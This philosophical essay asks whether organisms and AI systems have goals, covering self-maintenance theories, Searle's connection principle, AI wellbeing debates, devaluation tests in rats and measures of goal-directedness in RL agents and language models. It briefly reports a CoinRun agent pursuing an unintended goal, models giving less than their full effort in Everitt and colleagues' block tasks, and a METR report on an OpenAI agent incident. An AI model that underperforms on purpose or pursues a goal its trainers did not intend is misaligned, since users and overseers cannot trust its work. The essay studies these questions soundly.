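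Supporters of the account have replied that the self-maintaining system can include both parent and offspring, so that brooding maintains an organisation that lasts longer than any one animal. This explains why brooding has a function, but makes it less clear that brooding is the *mother's* end. Unlike a chain of octopuses, the mother has a body that acts as a unit and falls apart if she fails to maintain it. The account also becomes more like the historical theories it was supposed to replace as the chain gets longer.

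Jonas suggested a better answer, which is that the important question is what lasts. He remarked that if lasting were all that mattered, life need never have begun, since rocks last longer. Nahas argues similarly that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities over a whole life cycle. An octopus's way of life, for example, includes guarding its eggs and dying beside them.

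This fits the octopus very well, but it loses the simplest attraction of Jonas's argument, which is that everyone can agree on whether an octopus is alive. It is harder to say what belongs to her way of life without first deciding what she is aiming at. Nahas acknowledges that the approach he builds on could leave it unclear which systems it applies to.

### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Barandiaran and Rama propose a way to define goals without treating every goal as a means to staying alive. They begin with habits. Using a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, so the habit helps to sustain itself, much as a river cuts a bed that channels its water, which then cuts the bed deeper.

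Barandiaran and Rama don't think a single habit is enough to set a standard for action. They compare it to a parasite rather than to a creature with a life of its own. This gives them an answer to Babcock's objection, taken from Garson, that a panic disorder also helps to maintain itself and so would have a function on the organisational account. They locate the relevant standard in a whole web of habits that depend on one another. An act can then go wrong by disrupting the web even if it does the body no harm, as when a pianist in excellent health practises a faulty fingering.

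The answer isn't complete, because a bad habit can come to dominate the web. A man may arrange his friends, work and evenings around drinking, so that quitting would disrupt nearly everything he does. If the only standard were whether the web continues, quitting would count as a mistake.

To count as goal-directed on their account, behaviour has to meet three requirements:

- *Initiation*: the system starts an action that is distinct from what it was doing before, and the goal determines which action it is.
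- *Adjustment*: it compensates for disturbances or tries another way when the first one fails.
- *Termination*: it recognises success and moves on to something else, keeps trying in a way that depends on the goal, or gives up in a way that makes sense.

The marble and the heater don't meet the third requirement. The marble stops at the bottom of the bowl, but it doesn't then go on to something else. A woman looking for her keys stops looking when she finds them and goes to the door. If she remembers that she gave them to her sister, she stops looking without having found them.

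Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in babies. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches, but babies of about nine months often reach for A again. Barandiaran and Rama hold that these babies meet all three requirements, and that the error lies in poor coordination between the baby's goals and its patterns of movement. Whether reaching for A is a mistake depends on how it fits with the other things the baby is trying to do. The baby's survival doesn't explain the mistake, because the baby is in no danger.

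### Jaeger's case against present AI

The biologist Johannes Jaeger applied the idea of self-production to computers in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argued that present AI systems only imitate agents, for three reasons. Organisms produce themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm's target is supplied from outside. An organism's body and its information processing are inseparable, whereas engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. And organisms live in a "large world", where most problems have no clear definition, while an algorithm works in a small world where someone has already defined the problem.

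Jaeger's second reason rests on a real difference. When a bacterium processes information about sugar, the result helps determine whether the molecules doing the processing will continue to exist. A chess program does not repair its computer by playing well. An engineer can also stop the program, copy it to another machine and restart it from the same position, which nobody can do with a frog. A machine built to repair and power itself would be a harder case, but Jaeger was writing about existing AI.

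Jaeger's other reasons are weaker. The CoinRun agent's makers rewarded it only for reaching the coin, but it learned to go right and ran past the coin, so a target set from outside doesn't settle what a system will pursue. The contrast between large and small worlds seems to be a matter of degree. A request to make an essay less pompous doesn't come with a definition of success, but language models often handle such requests well. Jaeger could reply that they draw on text from people who live in a large world. That would explain where the ability came from, but children also learn from other people which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

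Some programs also seem to meet Barandiaran and Rama's three requirements. A program that repairs software starts work when a user reports a fault, tries another repair if the first fails a test, and stops when the tests pass or when it finds that the fault lies elsewhere. Barandiaran and Rama could object that the program's activities don't form a web that maintains itself, since it may learn nothing from one task to the next. That objection would be about where the program's goals come from and what supports them, not about how it starts, adjusts and stops.

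Jaeger therefore has a strong case if he means that no present AI system has survival as an end in the way a bacterium may. To show that such systems have no ends at all, he would need to show that every end depends on a need to survive. The octopus makes this doubtful even for animals, because she drives off the fish that come for her eggs during weeks when she does almost nothing to keep herself alive.

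## Does having an end require experience?

The octopus guarding her eggs probably feels something, and some philosophers think she could not have ends if she felt nothing. On this view, ends first appeared with consciousness, as James held, and Jonas was wrong to attribute them to single cells.

### Wanting, and what resembles it

In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield proposed that our core idea of a goal is the idea of wanting something. As Okasha describes Woodfield's view, we also have a broader idea that covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. A woman who crosses the street to buy bread has a goal in the core sense, while a missile might have one in the broader sense if its stored description of its target bridge works enough like her desire for bread.

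Nagel objected to Woodfield's approach on the grounds that some things have goals although nothing in them resembles wanting. Even if part of a tadpole's genetic material represents the frog it will become, he saw no useful sense in which that material is like a desire or a belief. He thought the approach also failed for organisms too simple to have intentions, for parts of organisms and for inanimate systems. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield may be right that biologists who attribute goals to organisms are to some extent treating them like people.

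Nagel's objection assumes that the tadpole's growth really has a goal, which Woodfield could deny. It is harder for Woodfield to say which resemblances count. The missile's stored description resembles a desire in what it does, but presumably not in how it feels. Someone who thinks feeling is essential to wanting will find the resemblance superficial, like that between a doll and a baby. So on Woodfield's account, having an end depends on experience only if wanting depends on experience.

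McShea and Babcock think that wanting may work much like simpler kinds of goal-directedness. In their view, thinking alone doesn't make anyone act. Someone who sets out to post a letter may stop to chat with a neighbour, but his desire to post it lasts through the chat and then makes him continue to the postbox. They suggest that the desire is a large pattern of brain activity surrounding the systems that think and move, as a ship's sound surrounds a torpedo. They admit that this is speculative and has no positive support from neurobiology yet.

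Even if they are right, we would know how desires guide people but not whether a desire has to feel like anything. Another of their examples suggests that the feeling can be slight. A man doesn't want to clear the pine cones from his front yard, but thinks he should. He looks for his coat, stops for a snack, answers a text message and eventually goes out to do it. A clear yard is his end, although he feels almost no attraction to it.

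### Water and H2O

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued for what he called the connection principle, that every unconscious mental state could in principle become conscious. He used it to criticize cognitive scientists, who often explained abilities such as vision and language by unconscious mental rules that nobody could become aware of. The principle also implies that a machine that could never be conscious has no desires.

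Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, gave a longer version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Real mental states differ from *as-if* ones, such as a lawn's thirst.
2. Unconscious mental states can be real. When we say that a man has a repressed hatred of his father, we mean it literally.
3. Every desire presents its object in one way and not another. A man can want water without wanting H2O. Searle called this feature the desire's *aspectual shape*.
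4. No description of behaviour or brain activity in physical terms amounts to an aspectual shape. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H2O, for example.
5. While a desire is unconscious, nothing exists of it except brain activity.
6. That brain activity can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it is capable of producing a conscious desire that has one.

Searle compared unconscious beliefs to poison. We call a substance poison because of what it can do, even while it sits in a bottle. Similarly, a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, because his brain is in a state that can produce that conscious thought.

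In *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, Kriegel (2003) notes that even an amoeba could arguably be conscious in some remote possible world, so the "could" in Searle's connection principle must mean something stronger. Kriegel suggests it means that the laws of psychology allow the state to be conscious.

Searle also considered people whose brains have the same "I want water" configuration as everyone else's, but who are built so that they can never become conscious of the desire. He replied that something is merely blocking the desire from consciousness. This reply preserves the principle, but it means that these people want water partly because of what the same configuration does in other people.

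Kriegel thinks the weakest premise is that an unconscious brain state has no aspectual shape of its own. Searle defended it by saying that there is no aspectual shape at the level of neurons. But neurons have relations to things outside the skull, and a brain state can carry information about those things, as tracks in snow carry information about a thief. Many philosophers hope to explain aspectual shape through such relations.

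They can make a good start with water and H2O. A chemist uses one concept when she sees rain or turns on a tap and another when she balances equations. The two concepts have different causes and effects in her brain, and someone who has never studied chemistry has only the first. This seems to explain how he can want water without wanting H2O, and the explanation doesn't mention experience.

Searle took a harder case from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a brain related to one in a certain way is related to the other in the same way. Searle concluded that if a being had no consciousness, nothing could make its thoughts be about rabbits rather than rabbit parts.

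Kriegel replies that Searle does not explain how consciousness solves this problem. If a conscious thought is about rabbits because of some subtle natural relation between the brain and rabbits, an unconscious state could have the same relation to them. If no natural relation explains it, Searle seems to rely on something supernatural. Searle could say that consciousness is a natural product of the brain and gives thoughts their aspectual shape, but that only restates the claim that needs explaining.

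Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but rejects Searle's argument for it. Searle held that brain activity is always enough to cause whatever mental states a person has. Ludwig asks why, if some brain activity can cause a conscious desire for water, other brain activity couldn't cause an unconscious one that is just as definite. Searle would have to say that the brain activity behind unconscious states can't cause definite states by itself, which is what he was trying to prove. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything besides potential consciousness that would make an unconscious state definite.

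A goal may not need to be as definite as Searle required. Kriegel describes a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether the fish's brain state carries information about a whale or about undetached whale parts, but the state still explains why the fish swims away. Whether the fish escapes also doesn't depend on which of the two it is fleeing.

### A person who feels nothing

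Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a person, and whose inner states affect one another as a person's do, but which feels nothing. When a zombie's room fills with smoke, it heads for the door, finds it locked, and looks for a key. It would sit down again if someone shouted that the smoke was only a stage effect. Does it want to reach the door?

The zombie wants to reach the door if a state's causal role makes it a desire. On this view, someone wants to reach the door if he is in a state that leads him to do whatever he believes will get him there, competes with his other desires, and normally stops driving him once he believes he has arrived. The zombie is in such a state, because we imagined it as functioning just like a person but without experience. But if a desire is by its nature something felt, the zombie only behaves as it would if it wanted to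 reach the door.

So we can't use the zombie to decide which definition is right, because each definition already determines whether a zombie has ends. Searle, who credited the zombie objection to the philosopher Ned Block, denied that a zombie could have desires. He argued that we could program one to say that it wants water but not H2O, yet nothing would determine what it meant by those words. This applies his argument about aspectual shape, so it has the same weak premise.

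In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have feelings and hopes about the weather but can't act and aren't even disposed to try. If they really hope for sunshine, a desire need not help produce behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to defining every desire by what it makes a creature do. But the Weather Watchers do nothing, so sunshine is not the end of any activity of theirs. A philosopher could accept that their hopes depend on feeling and still think that activity can have an end without feeling.

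Feeling also seems insufficient for having an end. Suppose a man feels drawn to a door, but the feeling would never lead him to walk toward it, plan a route or regret that it was locked. It would be odd to say he was trying to reach the door. By contrast, a man on his way to catch a train has that end even while thinking about something else, apparently because of how his desire to catch it governs what he does.

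Veit objects in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that a being with the complete functional organisation of a human would be conscious on most leading theories. In that case, zombies may be impossible. But a machine doesn't need a person's complete organisation to look for a way through a door, so we would still have to ask whether a simpler machine could want to get through without feeling anything.

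### Goals people do not notice

Searle described a man whom a hypnotist has told to crawl on the floor after waking. The man crawls, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepted that the man has an unconscious intention to obey the hypnotist. Psychologists have tried to produce less dramatic cases in the laboratory.

In *The Automated Will* (2001), John Bargh and colleagues gave 78 people a word-search puzzle. Some people's puzzles contained words about achievement, such as "win" and "strive", while the others' contained neutral words, such as "carpet". On later puzzles, the achievement group found an average of 26 words and the neutral group 21.5. In another experiment, participants made words from Scrabble tiles until a voice on an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of the achievement group kept going, compared with 22% of the others. Bargh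 and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of doing well without the participants' knowledge.

Christine Harris and colleagues repeated part of this work, though not the intercom experiment, in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013). With 98 participants, they found no benefit from the achievement words, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction. Bargh's team had reported a larger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one in a second experiment with 66 participants and again found no benefit.

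A 2016 review by Evan Weingarten and colleagues was more favourable to priming. It combined 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation, enough to put the average primed participant ahead of about 63% of unprimed participants. The review found little sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced the effect. But an average over many kinds of experiment can't show that any particular one works, and the failures to replicate are a good reason not to rely on the original word-search result.

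In 2007, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues used a different method, showing people a picture of a pound coin or a penny and then having them squeeze a handgrip to win a share of that amount. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture had appeared too briefly for them to report which coin it was. This design compares each person's effort across many trials, so it depends less on differences between groups.

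Even so, the participants knew they were squeezing to win money and were unaware only of how much was at stake. Bargh's participants likewise knew they were looking for words, and at most didn't know why they were trying so hard. These experiments are better evidence that unnoticed things affect how hard people pursue a goal than that people pursue goals they are wholly unaware of.

If a better experiment showed that people can pursue a goal without any awareness of it, that would refute the view that a goal must be conscious while someone pursues it. It would not refute Searle, who could say that the goal was still a brain state capable of producing a conscious desire. The participants would also have consciously wanted many things before the experiment, and their unconscious goals might depend on that history. The experiment therefore wouldn't show that a system that had never consciously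 wanted anything could pursue a goal.

Failing to find unconscious goals in people would not show that machines need consciousness to have goals. Human brains might need consciousness to coordinate a long series of actions, while a machine might do it another way, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need.

### Does frustrating a goal harm anyone?

A chess program that loses a game has failed to reach its goal, if it has one, but few people would say that losing was bad *for* the program. So even if a system can have goals without experience, it is a further question whether frustrating those goals harms it.

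In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, though they did not claim to prove it. They combined theories of what mental states are with theories of what makes a life go well. On a desire-satisfaction theory, for example, someone's life goes better when she gets what she wants, so if an AI system has desires, satisfying them might make its life go better. They concentrated on language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, and argued that these could have wellbeing without being conscious.

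In his 2026 reply, Veit defends the opposite view, that only a being capable of feelings such as pleasure and pain has wellbeing. He accepts for the sake of argument that a machine without consciousness could have desires and knowledge, and that a benefit need not be felt. On a desire-satisfaction theory, for example, a mother who wants her son rescued may benefit if rescuers reach him while she is in a dreamless sleep. The disagreement is about whether satisfying a desire can benefit a being that never feels anything.

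Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a principle they call Simple Connection, which holds that an individual is a welfare subject, meaning something that has wellbeing, if and only if it can have at least one welfare good, such as a satisfied desire. The philosopher Eden Lin had argued similarly that if one conscious being can be better off than another even though they feel exactly the same, it is hard to see why one of two beings that feel nothing couldn't also be better off than the other.

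Veit objects that the easier half of Simple Connection doesn't justify the whole. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need only one half, that anything capable of possessing a welfare good is a welfare subject. Veit's better objection is that this half also seems false. Health is plausibly a welfare good, and an orchid can be healthy, but Veit denies that it has wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a welfare good as contributing to the welfare of the *welfare subjects* that possess it, which allows other things to possess one too.

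Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use a zombie to test what consciousness would add. Suppose we give it one unchanging experience, of a plain white visual field. It would be strange if satisfying its desires then began to benefit it. They think adding a constant mild pleasure instead would make no difference either. They conclude that consciousness can't be an extra condition that turns a being with satisfied desires into one with wellbeing.

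Veit agrees about the white field but thinks the mild pleasure does create a welfare subject. In his view, satisfying the zombie's desires still doesn't benefit it, because the pleasure has nothing to do with those desires. He asks us to imagine instead an AI that feels motivated when it wants to help us and feels satisfaction when it succeeds. Most people would probably agree that success is good for this AI. But the feeling of satisfaction would be good for it even if satisfying its desires did not in itself benefit it, so the example doesn't show that feelings make satisfying desires matter.

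Sleep raises a further difficulty for the view that wellbeing requires consciousness. If a being had wellbeing only while conscious, the sleeping mother would have none until she woke. Defenders therefore usually require only the *capacity* for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being could then count as a welfare subject even if it never had an experience, which seems to defeat the point of requiring consciousness.

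Veit accepts this consequence. He imagines scientists who print an exact copy of a human being, keep it frozen and kill it five years later without ever waking it. He thinks the copy is obviously a welfare subject, though its wellbeing is zero. This is less obvious than he suggests. If killing the copy seems terrible, that may be because of the life it could have had, and someone might feel the same about an AI designed to become conscious but never switched on.

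Veit also holds that a desire matters to someone's wellbeing only if she has experienced it at least once. If a woman learned that she had worked all her life toward something that had never consciously attracted her, she might well feel that the desire was alien and that achieving it had done her no good. But she can compare this desire with others that she does feel. A being with only unfelt desires could not make that comparison, so they would not seem alien to it in this way. The example therefore supports Veit's view of people more than his view of machines.

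One can also wrong something without harming it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. If he is right, overriding an autonomous machine's choices might wrong the machine without making it worse off.

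## How can one test whether an AI system has goals?

We need a way to find out whether a machine has goals before we can ask whether it is wrong to override them. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing it to get the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing because food has so often followed pressing in the past. Watching the rat press doesn't show which explanation is right. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two by making rats averse to the food.

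### Spoiling the food

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. With no lever to press, it eats pellets and then gets an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. Rats in a control group get the pellets and the injection on separate days and go on liking pellets.
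3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

A rat that presses the lever to get food should now press less than the control rats do. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing as before, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one. The lever must deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn from the test itself that pressing now brings something nasty. A rat that presses less must therefore have combined two things it already knew, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty.

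This is close to what Perry found missing in the furnace, and it fits Taylor's account of purpose in terms of desire and belief. The test doesn't depend on how the rat came to be this way, so a rat that had formed by chance in a swamp could pass. Passing the test also doesn't show that the rat feels anything.

Whether rats pass the test depends on their training. According to Bouton, rats that can press freely for long sessions may form a habit after about 360 rewards. Rats that earned food only during 30-second tones were still goal-directed after about 1,054. In a later experiment, rats that could earn food in every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn it in only half of them did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they do once the reward becomes predictable. Dickinson had proposed that habits form when an animal no longer notices that how much it works affects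 what it gets. On either explanation, the same movement can be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

Experimenters can also lower the value of food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for one flavour of a drink and then had 45 minutes with either that flavour or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less if they had drunk the flavour they worked for than if they had drunk the other. The second flavour serves as a control, since any full mouse might be sluggish.

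*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gives a simple score for rats that have learned to press two levers for two different rewards. If V is the number of presses for the reward that kept its value and D the number for the other, the score is

(V − D) / (V + D).

A rat that presses 60 times for one and 20 times for the other scores 40/80, or 0.5, while a rat that presses equally for both scores 0. The formula uses only counts of choices, so it would work just as well for a machine.

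### Spoiling the coin

The Q-learner that opened a door to reach a coin shows how the test could apply to a trained system. It had learned to expect 10 points from taking the coin, 9 from opening the door and 3 from pressing a button that led nowhere. Suppose its trainers now put it beside the coin, give it no points for taking the coin, and repeat this until its estimate for taking the coin falls to 0. They then switch off its learning and put it back in front of the door.

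The system will open the door, because its stored estimate for that action is still 9. By Dickinson's test, it has a habit. A system that stored a map of what leads to what, and calculated the value of each action when it had to choose, would get 0.9 × 0 = 0 for opening the door and would press the button instead.

Butlin counted the Q-learner's door-opening as instrumental because of how the system had learned it. The test shows a weakness in that view, since a result can shape behaviour in training without guiding it afterwards. But this distinction is less sharp if the trainers leave the learning on. The Q-learner then makes one useless trip through the door, its estimate drops to 0, and it presses the button next time. It can adjust to the loss of the coin by trying the door, but it can't work out beforehand that the trip will be useless.

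Failing the test shows only that a particular outcome doesn't guide a particular action. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun would presumably keep running to the right if the coin lost its value, but moving right might still be its goal. A habit can also be part of a goal-directed activity, as when a driver changes gear without thinking on her way to the airport.

Many trained networks are also hard to test in this way, because the only way to change the value of an outcome is to train the network further, and this may directly change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to test. A rat, by contrast, can learn that pellets are nasty without the experimenter directly changing its lever-pressing.

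One can instead change what an action does, tell the system, and see whether it acts differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would act differently if they knew that their actions had different effects. The heater wired backward fails this test because it keeps cooling a cold room. A language model is easier to test than a heater or most game-playing networks because an experimenter can tell it that an action no longer works.

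### Agent or device?

Other tests leave the system alone and ask which description best predicts its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compared two sets of hypotheses. A "device" follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does, while an "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the agent hypotheses together give the observed behaviour a probability *a*, the device hypotheses give it *d*, and both sets start out equally likely, then

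probability that the system is an agent = a / (a + d).

One trial of this method used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and on its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different rules. The agent hypotheses include only four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the surprisal of each path under both sets of hypotheses, and a lower number means a better prediction.

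| Path | Surprisal if a device | Surprisal if an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward magenta, then to green, if an agent can't change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if an agent can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
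| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The difference of 6.9 in surprisal for the magenta balloon makes an agent roughly 940 times as likely as a device. The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence, because that balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there.

The path toward magenta and then green shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. The triangle's movements are the same in both rows, but the answer changes from device to agent once the analyst allows for changes of mind. The result also depends on the list of candidate goals. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation strongly favoured a device. Orseau and colleagues noticed that one might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on their list. The calculation therefore shows that the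 triangle wasn't looking for a balloon, not that it had no goal.

People compare goals informally in the same way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident involving OpenAI agents and attributed one motive to them rather than another. Anyone who makes such a comparison assumes that the agents had some motive.

Orseau and colleagues also described a general version that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives less weight to longer ones. This version has trouble separating agents from devices, because a program that works out the best way to a balloon is itself a mechanism. One of the device hypotheses will therefore contain such a program and predict everything the agent hypothesis predicts. It gets less weight only because the program makes it longer. Orseau and colleagues also considered penalising slow programs, but then nearly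 everything might look like an agent, so they suggested giving agents less weight to compensate. It is hard to know how much less without already having a view about which things are agents.

Their test and Dickinson's can also give different results. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues regard this network as a good case for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its millions of settings. But the network just responds to the position on the board, so if winning became worthless, it would keep making the same moves until someone retrained it, as a rat with a habit keeps pressing the lever.

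### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal with random choice instead of with a mechanism. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a system that makes a series of decisions, it is the average over its behaviour of

the sum, over decisions, of ln(probability that the goal hypothesis gave to the choice made) − ln(1 / number of options).

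To calculate how probable a system's behaviour is given a goal, one has to specify how well the system pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid adding further assumptions. They then use the level that best predicts what the system does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. (The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.)

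| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Average log of the best prediction | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese isn't choosing at random either, which explains the odd-looking score in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative in such cases. Without that change, a heater wired backward would score as high for keeping a room warm as a working one.

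The measure has some attractive properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. The maximum score is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices, because a longer series of successes is less likely to be an accident.

However, it doesn't solve Bedau's equilibrium problem. Suppose we treat the direction of a marble rolling in a bowl as a choice between left and right. The marble always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of getting there, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' method is more likely to exclude the marble, because it tests whether a goal predicts the motion better than a simple mechanical rule does, not just better than a coin toss.

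The analyst also has to choose which variables to look at. Anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. The analyst would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a user's program works afterwards. If the analyst leaves out a variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low.

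The measure also does not separate final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, a woman who can get bread only by reaching a shop will score at least as high for reaching the shop as for having bread. To find out which she is after, someone could use Dickinson's method by telling her that there is already bread at home and seeing whether she still goes out.

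One of their experiments shows that an agent can perform a task perfectly and still appear to have a different goal. A simulated agent had to reach a goal area on a grid without going over a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area, the best route earned a lower score for the agent's actual goal, because the area had become easier to reach by accident. The score stayed high if the analyst considered other goals, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the area, which fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those squares.

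Scores also depend on the situations in which the analyst observes the system. In CoinRun, for example, training runs alone would not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that methods of this kind fail when goals are vague or several agents act together. Their title suggests that goal-directedness depends on the observer, and the choices an analyst has to make partly support this. But once she has made them, she can't choose the score. For example, a mouse that moves at random scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, even if it looks hungry.

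### Do language models do their best?

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its abilities for a goal that someone has given it, and measured it by

(actual result − result of acting at random) / (result it could get by using its abilities fully − result of acting at random).

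In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Given how well it can measure, a model could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its ability to measure allowed.

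Everitt and colleagues tested what a model could do by giving it parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate only the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated how well it would choose blocks if its estimates were off by that much. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build them while some actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

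They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

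The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, which interested Perry and Bedau. In this test, a tower kept falling down, and the researchers recorded whether the model rebuilt it. The consistent ranking is some evidence that the score measures a real trait of the models, at least among simple tasks with blocks. The models are now old, so the results provide little evidence about how hard current ones try.

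A low score may not mean a weak goal. Someone may measure a plank five times if measuring is her whole job, but only once if she has a bookcase to finish by lunch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given models other aims, such as keeping answers short, and that they tested only the goal in the prompt. Their score therefore measures how fully a model serves a derived purpose, the one a user gave it. That is useful to know, but a machine with strong goals of its own could score badly.

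One of their experiments resembled Dickinson's. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. The model did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, though even with encouragement it fell far short of what it could do. Like the rats, it did less work when the result was presented as less valuable. But the model had learned from human writing, in which discouraged people do careless work, so it may have been imitating them.

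### Reading a goal inside a network

Okasha's account requires an inner representation of a goal, and researchers can look for one in a network because they can record all of its internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this search with tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square.

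The model did just as well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. In some grids, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

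This is close to a devaluation test. The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door, and the remaining 17% looks like habit. But unlike the test in rats, the experiment changed the layout as well as the key's usefulness, so the model may have fetched the key less often because it was less convenient to reach.

The researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to identify what was in each square of the grid from the language model's internal activity. The best probe was correct about 70% of the time. It located the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but was poor at locating walls.

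The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense if the probe's map was what the model believed. A person who walks into a wall in the dark may still be heading for the door. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the probe's map, though a wrong move may also fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the probe's map (82.5%). The researchers think this may be because they had to pick a single square for the goal when the map showed only roughly where it was. When they allowed for several possible positions, more moves fitted the map than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

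They also found signs of plans. Another small network could use the model's activity after it had reasoned about the problem to predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Using the model's activity before reasoning, the network predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing.

Reading a map out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it. You can read the time from a flagpole's shadow, but the flagpole doesn't use the shadow. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, the conditions for counting an inner state as a belief include that the system uses it, that it is mostly accurate, that it fits with other beliefs, and that it occurs across different subjects.

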